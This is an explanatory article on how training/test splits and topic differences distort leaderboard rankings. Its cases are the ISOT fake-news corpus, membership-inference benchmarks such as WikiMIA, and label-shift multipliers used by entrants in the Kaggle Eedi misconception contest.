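# Benchmark splits that can be exploited: how differences between training and test topics distort leaderboard rankings

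## How benchmarks are split and how leaderboards rank systems

A machine learning benchmark is a task with fixed data and a fixed scoring method on which many people test their systems, and a leaderboard ranks those systems by score. In 2024 the education company Eedi ran a contest of this kind, in which systems had to name the misconception behind a pupil's wrong answer in mathematics. Eedi's *From Wrong Answers to Real Insights* reports that many of the misconceptions in the test data never occurred in the training data. The third-placed team raised its score by multiplying its figures for the unseen misconceptions by a constant, and the fourth-placed team multiplied its figures for those seen in training by 0.4, according to *Kaggle Eedi 参加記録* by データアナリティクスラボ, a Japanese analytics firm that also entered the contest.

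Both multiplications use the way the organisers divided the questions, and neither makes a system better at understanding pupils. To see why they can still improve a system's ranking, one needs to know how benchmarks divide their data and what a leaderboard does with the result.

### Training, validation and test data

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) break a benchmark into four components: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to read a handwritten digit from a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of digits a system reads correctly. Each image is an item, and the digit it shows is its label.

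In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers fit a system to the training data, where they can see both items and labels, and then score it on test data that was not used for fitting. They hold back the test data because a program that only repeated the training labels would score perfectly on the training data but predict nothing useful on new data. The *Cross-validation* chapter in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, begins with this failure, which is called overfitting.

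Developers use a third part, the validation data, to compare settings. If they chose settings by test score, information about the test set would leak into the system, so they leave the test data until the end. When data are scarce, they may use cross-validation instead. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train five times, leaving out a different part each time, and average the five scores on the left-out parts.

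A test score is an average over the items in the test set. People use it to estimate the expected error, which is the average over all the items that the same process could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which this estimate is good. The test data must be independent of the system, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a standard bound for the last condition. If k systems are fixed before anyone looks at the n test items, the chance that any of their scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 100 systems and 10,000 items, the chance that any score is off by more than two percentage points is below 7%.

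The bound covers only sampling error. If the test items come from a different distribution than the one people care about, a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of performance on the wrong distribution.

### From scores to ranks

In *How to judge a competition*, Pavão defines a system's rank as one, plus the number of systems that scored higher, plus half the number of other systems with the same score. Scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 become ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.

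Rankings don't show how far apart scores are. In the Global Wheat Detection contest, third and fourth place were 0.0001 apart, and only the top three shared the $15,000 prize. When scores are this close, chance or a trick worth a hundredth of a percentage point can decide who wins money. Pavão repeatedly resampled the test sets of an earlier contest and found that the order of the entries was unstable with fewer than 1,000 test items and became stable, on most datasets, at around 10,000.

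If a benchmark has several tasks, the organisers must also choose how to combine the scores. Pavão gives an example with three systems and four tasks. The first system scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, the second 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and the third 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. The first system has the highest mean score, 0.625 against 0.60 for each of the others, but all three tie on average rank.

Contests add a deadline and repeated feedback. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines them as objectively scored problems that independent teams attempt in parallel within a set period. In the typical arrangement that Blum and Hardt describe, the host publishes the test items without their labels, each team submits a list of predicted labels, and the board ranks teams by their best submission. Teams then adjust their systems to the scores they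 get back, which breaks the condition that system and test data be independent. Kaggle, the platform that hosted the Eedi and wheat contests, therefore cuts the test set in two. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard while the contest runs. Scores on the other part make up the private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking. (Pavão and others call the public part the "validation set", which is easy to confuse with the validation data that a team sets aside for itself.)

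Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle contests, and Pavão takes their results to mean that overfitting to the public leaderboard is uncommon. That is reassuring only about overfitting to quirks of the public part of the test set, which a private leaderboard exposes. A private leaderboard can't expose a team that has found a regularity common to both parts. If the host split the test set at random, both parts have the same mix of subjects and sources, so an adjustment that raises the score on one will usually raise it on the other.

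### Four ways to split the same articles

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 newspaper articles and wants a system that distinguishes opinion pieces from news reports. The articles come from ten newspapers (100 each), cover five subjects (200 each) and span five years. The researcher will train the system on 800 articles and test it on the other 200.

| Split | Training data | Test data | What the test score estimates |
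| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 800 articles drawn by lot | the other 200 | performance on more articles from the same papers, subjects and years |
| Grouped by source | everything from eight newspapers | everything from the other two | performance on an unfamiliar newspaper |
| Topic-disjoint | politics, business, sport and science | health | performance on an unfamiliar subject |
| By date | the oldest 800 | the newest 200 | performance on articles not yet written |

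The random split is the common default, and it is right when the items are independent of one another, but news articles are not. If two newspapers report the same court case, an 80/20 random split has a 32% chance of putting one report in training and the other in the test set. If ten newspapers report it, the chance that both sets contain at least one of the reports is about 89%. The scikit-learn manual warns that shuffling dated news articles inflates the score, because the test articles are then artificially close in time to the training articles.

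Grouping data by source or person addresses another form of the same problem. Pavão gives the example of a system that has to diagnose new patients from microscope images of cells, where the dataset has several images from each patient. If the images are split individually, the same patients can appear in both the training and test sets, and the system can score well by recognising them. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this. Splitting by image is an easy mistake to make because scikit-learn's convenience function for splitting data cannot take groups into account.

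Here, a topic is any grouping of items by subject, source, domain or essay prompt, whether labelled by a person or inferred by a program. The topic distribution is the share of items in each topic. In a topic-disjoint split, no topic label appears in both the training and test data. Researchers in authorship verification, the task of judging whether the same person wrote two texts, often use such splits because they want systems that recognise a writer's style regardless of topic. The organisers of the PAN contests in that field used fan fiction covering some 4,000 "fandoms", the stories or series that fans write about, and treated each fandom as a topic (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024, *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*).

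These splits are less distinct in practice than in the table. The newest 200 articles may mostly cover one election, and the two newspapers in the test set may both be financial dailies. Splitting by date or source then unintentionally changes the topics too.

### Split artefacts

A split artefact is a pattern that comes from how people divided or collected the data rather than from the task, and that a system can use to raise its score. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails on the task. Systems often learn shortcuts without their developers intending it.

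The test topics may differ from the training topics, as they did in the Eedi contest. An entrant who finds out which topics or labels are common in the test set can adjust their system's predictions to favour them. That system then scores higher than an equally good one whose developers didn't know or didn't make the adjustment.

Test topics that count as unseen may share content with training topics without anyone noticing, a problem Sawatphol and colleagues call topic leakage. In their example, restaurants are a training topic and cooking is a test topic, so the split is topic-disjoint by its labels, but much of the vocabulary is the same. They cite earlier evidence of this in the PAN data, where supposedly separate fandoms shared names and keywords, and systems scored about as well on "unseen" topics as on familiar ones. A system that relies on topical words then looks robust and may outrank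 one that has learned more about style.

The topic may also predict the label. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case its authors encountered, in which a startup wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences besides the disease. A random split would not have exposed the problem, because the same differences would have been present in both the training and test data.

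### Covariate shift and label shift

Covariate shift and label shift are two ways training and test data can differ. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs x (here, articles) while the probability of each label y given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Under label shift, labels become more or less common, while the distribution of inputs within each label, P(x | y), stays the same.

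To illustrate covariate shift, suppose a benchmark covers only politics and sport, and 40% of politics articles and 10% of sport articles are opinion pieces in both the training and test data. The training data have 400 articles on each subject, so 200 of the 800 (25%) are opinion pieces. The test data have 20 articles on politics and 180 on sport, so 26 of the 200 (13%) are opinion pieces. The overall share falls because the mix of subjects has changed, while the share within each subject stays the same. A system that had learned both subjects perfectly would need no adjustment, but a weaker one could still gain if its developers knew about the mix and concentrated on sport.

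As an example of label shift, suppose that the word "I" occurs in 60% of opinion pieces and 10% of reports, in both the training and test data. The training data contain 400 articles of each kind, so "I" occurs in 240 opinion pieces and 40 reports, and an article containing it is an opinion piece 86% of the time. The test data contain 20 opinion pieces and 180 reports, so "I" occurs in 12 opinion pieces and 18 reports, and an article containing it is an opinion piece only 40% of the time.

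*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift subtle. The first example shows why, because the change in subjects also reduced the share of opinion pieces. *Environment and Distribution Shift* suggests asking whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Covariate shift is the natural assumption if the input causes the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural assumption when a disease becomes more common. Concept shift is a different problem, in which the meaning of the labels changes. For example, what counts as "local news" depends on where the newspaper is.

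Many benchmarks create one of these shifts on purpose to test whether systems generalise, as in the topic-disjoint splits of authorship verification. Pavão advises that the parts of a dataset should share a distribution unless the shift is part of the task. A shift becomes a fault when entrants can raise their scores by knowing about it. In the label-shift example, a system that calls every article containing "I" an opinion piece gets 174 of the 200 test articles right, or 87%. A system that ignores the text and calls every article a report gets 90% and ranks higher.

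Whether that is an exploit depends on why the test set has 20 opinion pieces and 180 reports. If newspapers run nine reports for every opinion piece, a developer should allow for it. The usual method is to weight each training item by how common its label is in the test data relative to the training data, which gives 0.2 for opinion pieces and 1.8 for reports. But if the proportions only reflect which articles the researcher had left over, the gain will disappear outside the benchmark. The weighting also fails if the test data contain topics or labels that are missing from the training data, because there are no training items to weight. A topic-disjoint split creates that condition deliberately, so entrants who want to adjust for it need another source of information.

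### Metrics

How much an artefact raises a system's score also depends on the metric. Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of articles labelled opinion that really are opinion pieces) and recall (the share of opinion pieces that the system finds), so it is low if either is low. In the example, the system that looks for "I" has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.48. The system that labels everything a report has a higher accuracy, but its F1 is zero because it finds no opinion pieces.

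AUC is the chance that a system scores a random positive item higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does the system that ignores the text. The system that looks for "I" has an AUC of 0.75 on both the training and test data, because AUC compares the scores of opinion pieces with those of reports and does not depend on the number of each.

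Average precision scores a ranked list. It is the mean of the precision at each position where a correct answer appears, so a list with only one correct answer scores 1 if that answer is first and 0.25 if it is fourth. The Eedi contest averaged this measure over all questions, counting only the top 25 suggestions for each. Multiplying the ranking scores of unseen misconceptions by a constant moved those misconceptions up the lists.

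Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for full agreement. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If two rankings of four systems differ only by a swap of the top two, tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.8. A swap of the bottom two gives the same values. With fifty systems, a swap of the top two leaves tau above 0.99, so two rankings can have a very high rank correlation and still put different systems first.

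## When topic or source gives away the answer

The startup took its healthy blood samples from students, so its classifier could recognise students. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes such shortcuts in general. Text benchmarks have the same problem when their builders collect each class from a different place, because topic or source then predicts the label.

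### Why training favours the easy feature

Training changes a system's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. Nothing in the procedure specifies which features the developers want the system to use. If two features both predict the label, the system will usually rely mostly on the one that is easier to extract.

A simple method called the passive–aggressive classifier shows how this happens. It multiplies the value of each feature in an article by a weight and adds up the results. Here, a positive total means "real" and a negative total means "fake". The classifier goes through the training articles one at a time. If an article's total is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, the weights stay the same. Otherwise, each weight changes in proportion to its feature's value in that article, just enough to bring the total to 1 for a real article or −1 for a fake one.

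Now suppose that every real article scores +3 on "reads like newswire copy" and +1 on "is factually accurate", while every fake article scores −3 and −1. The style values are larger because style shows in almost every sentence, while accuracy barely affects the wording. The weights start at zero, so the first real article has a total of 0, which is too low. The update sets the style weight to 0.3 and the accuracy weight to 0.1, which raises the total to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Every real article now totals 1, and every fake one totals −1. No further article triggers an update, so training ends after one article, with style supplying 90% of every total. An accurate article from a local paper that doesn't write like a newswire (−3 on style, +1 on accuracy) totals −0.8, so the classifier labels it fake.

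A random split can't reveal this because all the test articles have the same two combinations of values as the training articles. The classifier scores 100%. A classifier that used only accuracy would also score 100%, so the two would tie on the leaderboard.

Verma (2026) makes a general version of this argument in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*. Each news article combines content that bears on its truth with a "provenance signature", the formatting and house style of its publisher. If no publisher in a dataset has both true and false articles, a rule based on content and a rule based on the signature can have exactly the same error. Training then settles on the signature because it is much easier to extract than truth. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model removes the ambiguity.

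### The ISOT fake-news corpus

Verma's example is the ISOT corpus, which many researchers use to train and test fake-news detectors. It has 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Published systems routinely report accuracies and F1 scores above 0.98 on it. Such high scores are odd because detecting fake news normally requires evidence from outside the text.

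Verma looked for three split artefacts. The first is a subject field that comes with every article. Real articles have one of two subjects, "politicsNews" or "worldnews". Fake articles have one of six others, such as "News", "left-news" and "Middle-east". No subject occurs in both classes, so a classifier that saw only this field and none of the text reached an F1 of 1.000. (Researchers use classifiers that see only part of the input as a general check on datasets.)

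The second artefact is the agency's name, which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The third is the corpus's 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of them fake articles. After an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training data.

Verma trained a logistic regression, another simple linear classifier, on the titles and bodies of the articles, without the subject field. Its F1 was 0.9935. F1 fell to 0.9865 after removing the duplicates, 0.9886 after removing the agency's name, and 0.9814 after removing both, which is only 1.2 points lower than the original score.

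The score stayed high because the two groups of publishers write differently throughout. The words that counted most towards "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are conventions of newswire reports. Those that counted most towards "fake" included "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages with embedded clips and image credits. When Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words from the vocabulary, F1 was still 0.926. It was 0.933 with only 543 training articles, and 0.927 with headlines alone. A score that stays high after known leaks are removed is therefore weak evidence that the system is doing the task, because the shortcut may be spread across too many words to delete.

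### What happens when the topics change

Verma then built a topic-disjoint split. The training data had real articles on US politics and fake ones from "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test data had real world news and fake articles from "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". The passive–aggressive classifier, which was the best linear system on the ordinary split, fell from an F1 of 0.991 on that split to 0.807 on the topic-disjoint one.

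Part of this fall comes from a change in the share of fake articles, which was 46.1% in the ordinary test set but only 11.9% in the topic-disjoint one. F1 depends on that share because more real articles give a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. To remove this effect, Verma used prior-matched resampling, where "prior" means the share of each class. The procedure keeps all the fake test articles, draws real ones at random until 46.1% of the sample is fake, computes F1, and averages it over 20 such draws. The resulting F1 was 0.943, a fall of 4.8 points, compared with 18.4 points without resampling.

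Verma attributes most of the 18-point fall to the change in class shares and to a decision threshold that no longer suited the data. The arithmetic suggests a slightly different reading, because the classifier's false-alarm rate also rose. On the ordinary split, it called 24 of 4,186 real articles fake, a rate of 0.6%. Its precision and recall on the topic-disjoint test imply a rate of about 5.5%, or about 530 false alarms among some 9,700 real articles, compared with roughly 1,250 fake articles caught. Resampling leaves only about 1,530 real articles, which produce about 84 false alarms at the same rate, so precision recovers from 0.70 to 0.94.

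If only the class shares had changed, and not the error rates, F1 would have been about 0.97. Verma's split by date supports this estimate, since it also produced a test set with few fakes (11.3%) and F1 was 0.977. Label shift alone therefore lowers F1 by a point or two. F1 fell much further here because the new topics both made false alarms nearly ten times as frequent and came with a test set that had many more real articles that could be mistaken for fakes.

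Average precision, which needs no threshold, measures how well a system ranks the test articles from most to least likely to be fake. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, or 5.2 points. Verma treats average precision as immune to label shift, but it depends partly on the share of fakes, since a random ranking has an average precision equal to that share. The split by date had nearly the same share of fakes and an average precision of 0.996, so label shift can explain very little of the 5.2 points. AUC, which doesn't depend on class shares, also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.987. Even with an AUC that high, 30% of the articles the system flagged as fake were real.

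The same test changed the ranking. Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, on the same articles and splits. DistilBERT can represent word order and context, which the linear classifiers mostly ignore.

| System | F1, ordinary split | Average precision, ordinary split | F1, topic-disjoint | Average precision, topic-disjoint | F1 after resampling, topic-disjoint |
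| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.259 | 0.871 | 0.689 |
| Passive–aggressive | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 0.807 | 0.948 | 0.943 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.990 | 0.9995 | 0.806 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression | 0.981 | 0.9985 | 0.700 | 0.902 | 0.910 |

DistilBERT ranks first of the four on the ordinary split but last on every measure in the topic-disjoint columns. It caught 99.9% of the fake articles in the topic-disjoint test only because it labelled almost everything fake, including about 77% of the genuine world news articles. A better threshold would have raised its F1 considerably, to 0.80, but the passive–aggressive classifier reaches 0.89 with its own best threshold. Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and DistilBERT had lower average precision than the passive–aggressive classifier every time.

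By contrast, the ordinary split gives almost no evidence about how to rank the next two systems. The passive–aggressive classifier beat the support vector machine by three articles out of 7,766, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but a leaderboard would still have listed them second and third.

Developers could not have predicted DistilBERT's failure from their own validation data. Without labelled articles on the test topics, they have to validate on articles from the training topics, where DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995. The split by date would not have revealed the problem either. DistilBERT still led on that split, with an F1 of 0.992 against 0.977, presumably because the publishers' house styles changed little over the period.

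Verma argues that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to fit the publishers' signatures more closely, and so lost more when those signatures changed. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on one pretrained model and one standard training recipe, with no search for better settings. Different tuning might reduce DistilBERT's fall.

All the real articles in the topic-disjoint test still came from Reuters, so a system could still score better by recognising the agency's style. To remove that advantage, Verma tested the systems on LIAR, a benchmark of short political statements rated by PolitiFact's fact-checkers. After training on all of ISOT, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.54, the passive–aggressive classifier 0.56 and DistilBERT 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. All three were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement real. DistilBERT again ranked first, but with scores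 this low the order hardly matters.

The LIAR result doesn't isolate the effect of source. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles average 415, so length and format changed along with the publishers. A system with some ability to judge articles might still fail on single sentences.

This audit covers one corpus and is the work of one independent researcher. Because each ISOT subject belongs to a single class, nobody can use the corpus to test whether a system separates real from fake articles on the same subject. A change of subject also changes which outlets or sections the articles come from, so the 5.2-point loss in average precision can't be attributed to topic alone.

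Some evidence from a related task suggests that the pattern is not limited to ISOT. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained detectors to distinguish human from machine writing. For every human text, they generated machine-written texts on the same topic, so topic did not give away the class, and they deleted obvious signs such as an opening "Certainly!". The detectors were still nearly perfect on text like their training data, but much worse on text from unfamiliar prompts, language models or domains. The drops correlated with shifts in features such as verb tense and pronoun use, though no single feature accounted for all of them.

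### When the split itself creates the label

In ISOT, the link between source and label came from where the researchers found their articles. In some benchmarks the link is tighter, because the split defines the label. The main example is membership inference, the task of judging whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Texts that were are members, and the rest are non-members. People want to infer membership to find out whether a developer used copyrighted books, whether a model has already seen a test set, or whether it still holds data its developer tried to make it "unlearn".

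In a sound test, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CheckMIABench*, a coin flip decides whether the detection method gets a member or a non-member, and both come from the same distribution. A method that ignores the model can then be right only half the time, so any better result must reflect information in the model. This guarantee fails if the two groups differ in anything besides membership. For example, if every training text and no other text began with the same stock phrase, a program could identify members almost perfectly by looking for the phrase, even if the model had retained nothing.

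Such a test is easy to set up for a small classifier, because the researcher can hold back a random part of the data before training. It is hard for large language models, because most developers don't disclose their training data. WikiMIA, a 2023 benchmark, uses dates instead. It labels Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. These labels should be right for a model trained on Wikipedia between those dates. But the date also gives away every label, and so does anything else that changed over time, including the pages' topics.

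*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) was the first paper to show how much this matters across many such benchmarks. It tested "blind" classifiers, which never query the language model. The simplest one for WikiMIA extracted the dates mentioned in a text and labeled the text a member if none was later than 2022. At a threshold where each method wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the date rule found 52.3% of members, a classifier that only counted words found 94.7%, and the best published method that queried the model found 43.2%.

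Blind classifiers beat the best published result on all eight datasets tested, though the margins varied. On a dataset of books from Project Gutenberg, the blind classifier found 55.1% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, against 18.8% for the best published method. On a dataset of scientific preprints, the figures were 2.7% and 2.5%. Its builders had tried to remove the problem by taking members from February 2023 and non-members from March 2023. The two months still differed, as the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", a model released that month.

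The comparison can be unfair to detection methods, because the word-counting classifier learned from labelled members and non-members, which most detection methods don't get. On a benchmark of book excerpts, the blind classifier's AUC was 0.914, against 0.880 for the best real method, but it fell to 0.803 when Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both its training and test data. This is less of a problem for WikiMIA, where the date rule needed no training and still did better than the detection methods. Even when the comparison is unfair, a blind classifier that does clearly better than chance shows that the labels can be guessed without the model.

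Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, repeated the check with a different blind classifier. On WikiMIA, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members) was about 0.86. Braun also tried it on texts from the Pile, a public training dataset with a held-out validation part. In four comparisons between the training and validation parts, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance. So the high score on WikiMIA comes from how its builders chose the texts.

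Braun concludes that no score on WikiMIA can count as evidence of memorisation. Memorisation and the difference in dates would both raise a method's score, and the benchmark can't separate them. Even so, the models in Braun's study may well have memorised some of the older pages.

Detection methods can pick up such differences even when nobody intends them to. Many of them start from perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. Training texts tend to have lower perplexity, but so do predictable kinds of text. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, showed this by using a perplexity-based method to separate two groups of texts that were both non-members. The method was detecting topic rather than membership when it reached an AUC of 0.63 for coding against mathematics, 0.80 for coding against instruction-following tasks and 0.91 for coding against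 general questions.

### What this does to rankings of detection methods

If the difference in dates or topics raised every method's score equally, the ranking would stay the same. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data are public. They built a benchmark in which members and non-members had closely matching vocabularies and, where available, matching dates and quality ratings. A blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on it. They then made a second version with the same non-members but with members chosen without matching, and compared 14 methods on both versions.

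The shift raised some scores and lowered others. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the AUC of plain perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of Zlib, which compares a text's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it, by 0.31. The difference between the two methods' scores therefore changed by 0.60, while on the matched benchmark the best and worst methods' averages are only 0.22 apart. Subtracting the same amount from every score therefore can't correct a ranking from a shifted benchmark.

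The methods seem to rank very differently on the matched benchmark than on WikiMIA. Min-K%++, which focuses on the words in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probability, had the best published result on WikiMIA at the time of Das and colleagues' study, but its AUC on the matched benchmark was 0.56. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first with 0.68, and Min-K%, which Min-K%++ refined, had 0.66. The models tested also differed, so the difference in data may not fully explain the change in ranking.

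Sometimes the leading method stays first but by a smaller margin. Braun describes a method that reads a model's internal activations. On WikiMIA it had an AUC of 0.698, 4.3 points ahead of the next best. Its developers also tested it on models that other researchers had trained on data deliberately mixed with items from two question-answering benchmarks. In these tests, members and non-members came from the same benchmarks, and the method's AUCs were 0.540 and 0.519, still first by 1.0 and 1.9 points. These models had seen the items only once or twice, which also makes detection harder.

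The problem also affects audio. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes an attack with an AUC of 0.938 on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. A blind classifier that used only acoustic features reached 0.998. For one audio model in the study, attack scores and blind scores correlated at 0.78, so the attack tended to look strongest where the blind classifier did.

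WikiMIA is still used despite this. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) tests a new detection method on three benchmarks, including WikiMIA and a newer version of it. A method could rank high on either because it detects memorised text, tells old pages from new ones, or does both.

Cleaner benchmarks have not yet produced a settled ranking. Zhang and colleagues held back random examples before training a seven-billion-parameter model on more than two million others, and blind classifiers scored only 0.52 to 0.53 on their data. Min-K%++ ranked first, but its average AUC was only 0.529, compared with 0.513 for Zlib. The methods did better when the same researchers fine-tuned models on a single subject. Detection on that subject reached AUCs between 0.77 and 0.84, but it stayed close to chance on subjects left out of the training.

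Wang and colleagues matched the groups another way, by taking a model partway through training and comparing texts it had already seen with texts due later in the same shuffled order. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None of the six published methods did significantly better than chance on any of the five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On the smallest model, the top method had an AUC of 0.513 and the bottom one 0.487, each with a standard error of 0.013. A leaderboard could still rank these methods, but a new sample of texts might well change the order.

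## Entries tuned to the topics of the test set

The classifiers trained on ISOT learned to recognise Reuters without anyone intending it, but contest entrants sometimes exploit topics on purpose. They work out which topics or labels the hidden test set contains and adjust their systems to match. Entrants did this in the Eedi contest and in one on detecting AI-written essays, both Kaggle contests about school work.

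### The Eedi contest

Eedi has tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions in which a wrong answer often points to a particular misconception, but it had no record of which answer went with which misconception. Labeling them by hand is difficult and very time-consuming, as Eedi's chief data scientist, Simon Woodhead, wrote in *From Data to Discovery* (2024). The company offered $55,000 in prizes for systems that could add the labels, and 1,449 teams entered.

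In one question, pupils had to work out 5 × 4 + 6 ÷ 2. The correct answer is 23. A pupil who answers 13 has probably worked from left to right, adding 6 to 20 and then halving the result. An entry received the question, the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had to find the matching misconception in a list of 2,587 short descriptions. It could submit 25 ranked suggestions. Under the contest's metric, MAP@25, an entry got 1 point for putting the matching misconception first, 1/2 for putting it second, 1/25 for putting it 25th and nothing for leaving it out.

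The 1,869 training questions covered only part of the list. In *Eedi コンペ参戦記*, kaerururu, a member of the seventh-placed team, counted 983 misconceptions (38%) with no training example. Most teams' systems could still suggest these, because they compared texts and so could score a misconception without a training example. One model, the retriever, picked out the misconceptions whose descriptions best fitted the question and the wrong answer. A second, usually larger model, the reranker, then put those candidates in order.

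Entrants soon saw a sign that the test data differed from the training data. Kyohei Uto's slides on the contest (2025) list a forum post whose title gives a cross-validation score of 0.490 and a leaderboard score of 0.352 for the same approach.

Some teams responded by adding training data. The fourth- and fifth-placed teams used language models to write new questions, mostly for misconceptions missing from the original data. データアナリティクスラボ, which came 168th, generated ten questions for each of the 2,587 misconceptions. Such data can make a system better at recognising unfamiliar misconceptions. The multipliers used by the third-, fourth- and seventh-placed teams don't change the models, only how readily the entry predicts an unseen misconception.

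### Two submissions to measure the mix

The third-placed team suspected that most of the test answers were misconceptions that did not appear in the training data. To check, it made one submission with only misconceptions from the training data and another with only unseen ones. The second scored roughly three times as high as the first, and the team concluded that about three quarters of the test answers were unseen. This is a form of leaderboard probing, because the team used the submissions to learn about the hidden labels.

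The inference needs an assumption. Let p be the share of test items whose answer is an unseen misconception. Those items all score zero in the seen-only submission, because the right answer can't be on the list. If the system's average score on the remaining items is a, the submission scores (1 − p)a. If its average on the unseen items is b when it suggests only unseen misconceptions, the other submission scores pb. The ratio of the two scores is therefore

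pb / (1 − p)a,

which equals p / (1 − p) only if a and b are the same.

Suppose the two submissions scored 0.15 and 0.45. If accuracy is equal on both groups (a = b = 0.6), then p is 0.75. If a is 0.75, then 1 − p is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2, so p is 0.8 and b is about 0.56. If a is 0.5, then p is 0.7 and b is about 0.64. All three cases produce the same pair of scores.

The direction of the error is unclear. The system was trained on examples of the seen misconceptions, which should raise a. But it chooses from 1,604 misconceptions in the seen-only submission and only 983 in the unseen-only submission, which should raise b.

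The seventh-placed team instead assumed that every unseen misconception on the published list of candidates was the answer to at least one test item. This is plausible, since Eedi had little reason to list a misconception that occurred nowhere in its data. The assumption implies that at least 983 test items had unseen answers, so competitors could infer part of the test set's make-up from the list.

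The team multiplied its predictions for unseen misconceptions by a constant, and its score rose from 0.655 to 0.662. An entry would gain the same 0.007 by moving the right answer from second place to first on 1.4% of the items. For comparison, combining its members' pipelines had raised the team's score from 0.625 to 0.635. According to kaerururu, the third-placed entrant used the multiplier alone to climb to the top of the public leaderboard about two days before the competition ended.

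### The correction behind the multiplier

These multipliers are rough versions of a standard correction for label shift. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a training item x has the label y is

P_train(y | x) = P(x | y) · P_train(y) / P_train(x).

Under label shift, P(x | y) has the same value in the test data:

P_test(y | x) = P(x | y) · P_test(y) / P_test(x).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes P(x | y) and gives

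P_test(y | x) = P_train(y | x) · [P_test(y) / P_train(y)] · [P_train(x) / P_test(x)].

The last factor is the same for every label, so it can't change their order. The adjusted probability of a label is therefore proportional to the trained probability times the ratio of the label's test frequency to its training frequency.

We can check this with the newspaper example from the first section. In the training data, an article containing "I" was an opinion piece with probability 0.857, and the ratios were 0.2 for opinion pieces and 1.8 for reports. Multiplying gives 0.857 × 0.2 = 0.171 for opinion pieces and 0.143 × 1.8 = 0.257 for reports. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.40 for an opinion piece, which matches the share of opinion pieces among test articles containing "I".

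The formula doesn't work for the Eedi contest's unseen misconceptions, because their training frequency is zero. The third-placed team could still measure how much probability its system gave them. It multiplied the probability of every unseen candidate by the same constant C, chosen so that together they held 75% of the total predicted probability. If they held 40% before, C is (0.75/0.40) / (0.25/0.60) = 4.5. This correction changes the balance between seen and unseen misconceptions and assumes that the system has the relative frequencies within each group right.

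Suppose the system has three candidate misconceptions left for one wrong answer. A and C occur in the training data, and B does not. The fourth-placed team multiplied the scores of misconceptions seen in training, here A and C, by 0.4, which ranks the candidates the same way as multiplying B's score by 2.5.

| Candidate | In training data? | System's probability | Unseen × 4.5, rescaled | Seen × 0.4, rescaled |
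| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | no | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| C | yes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

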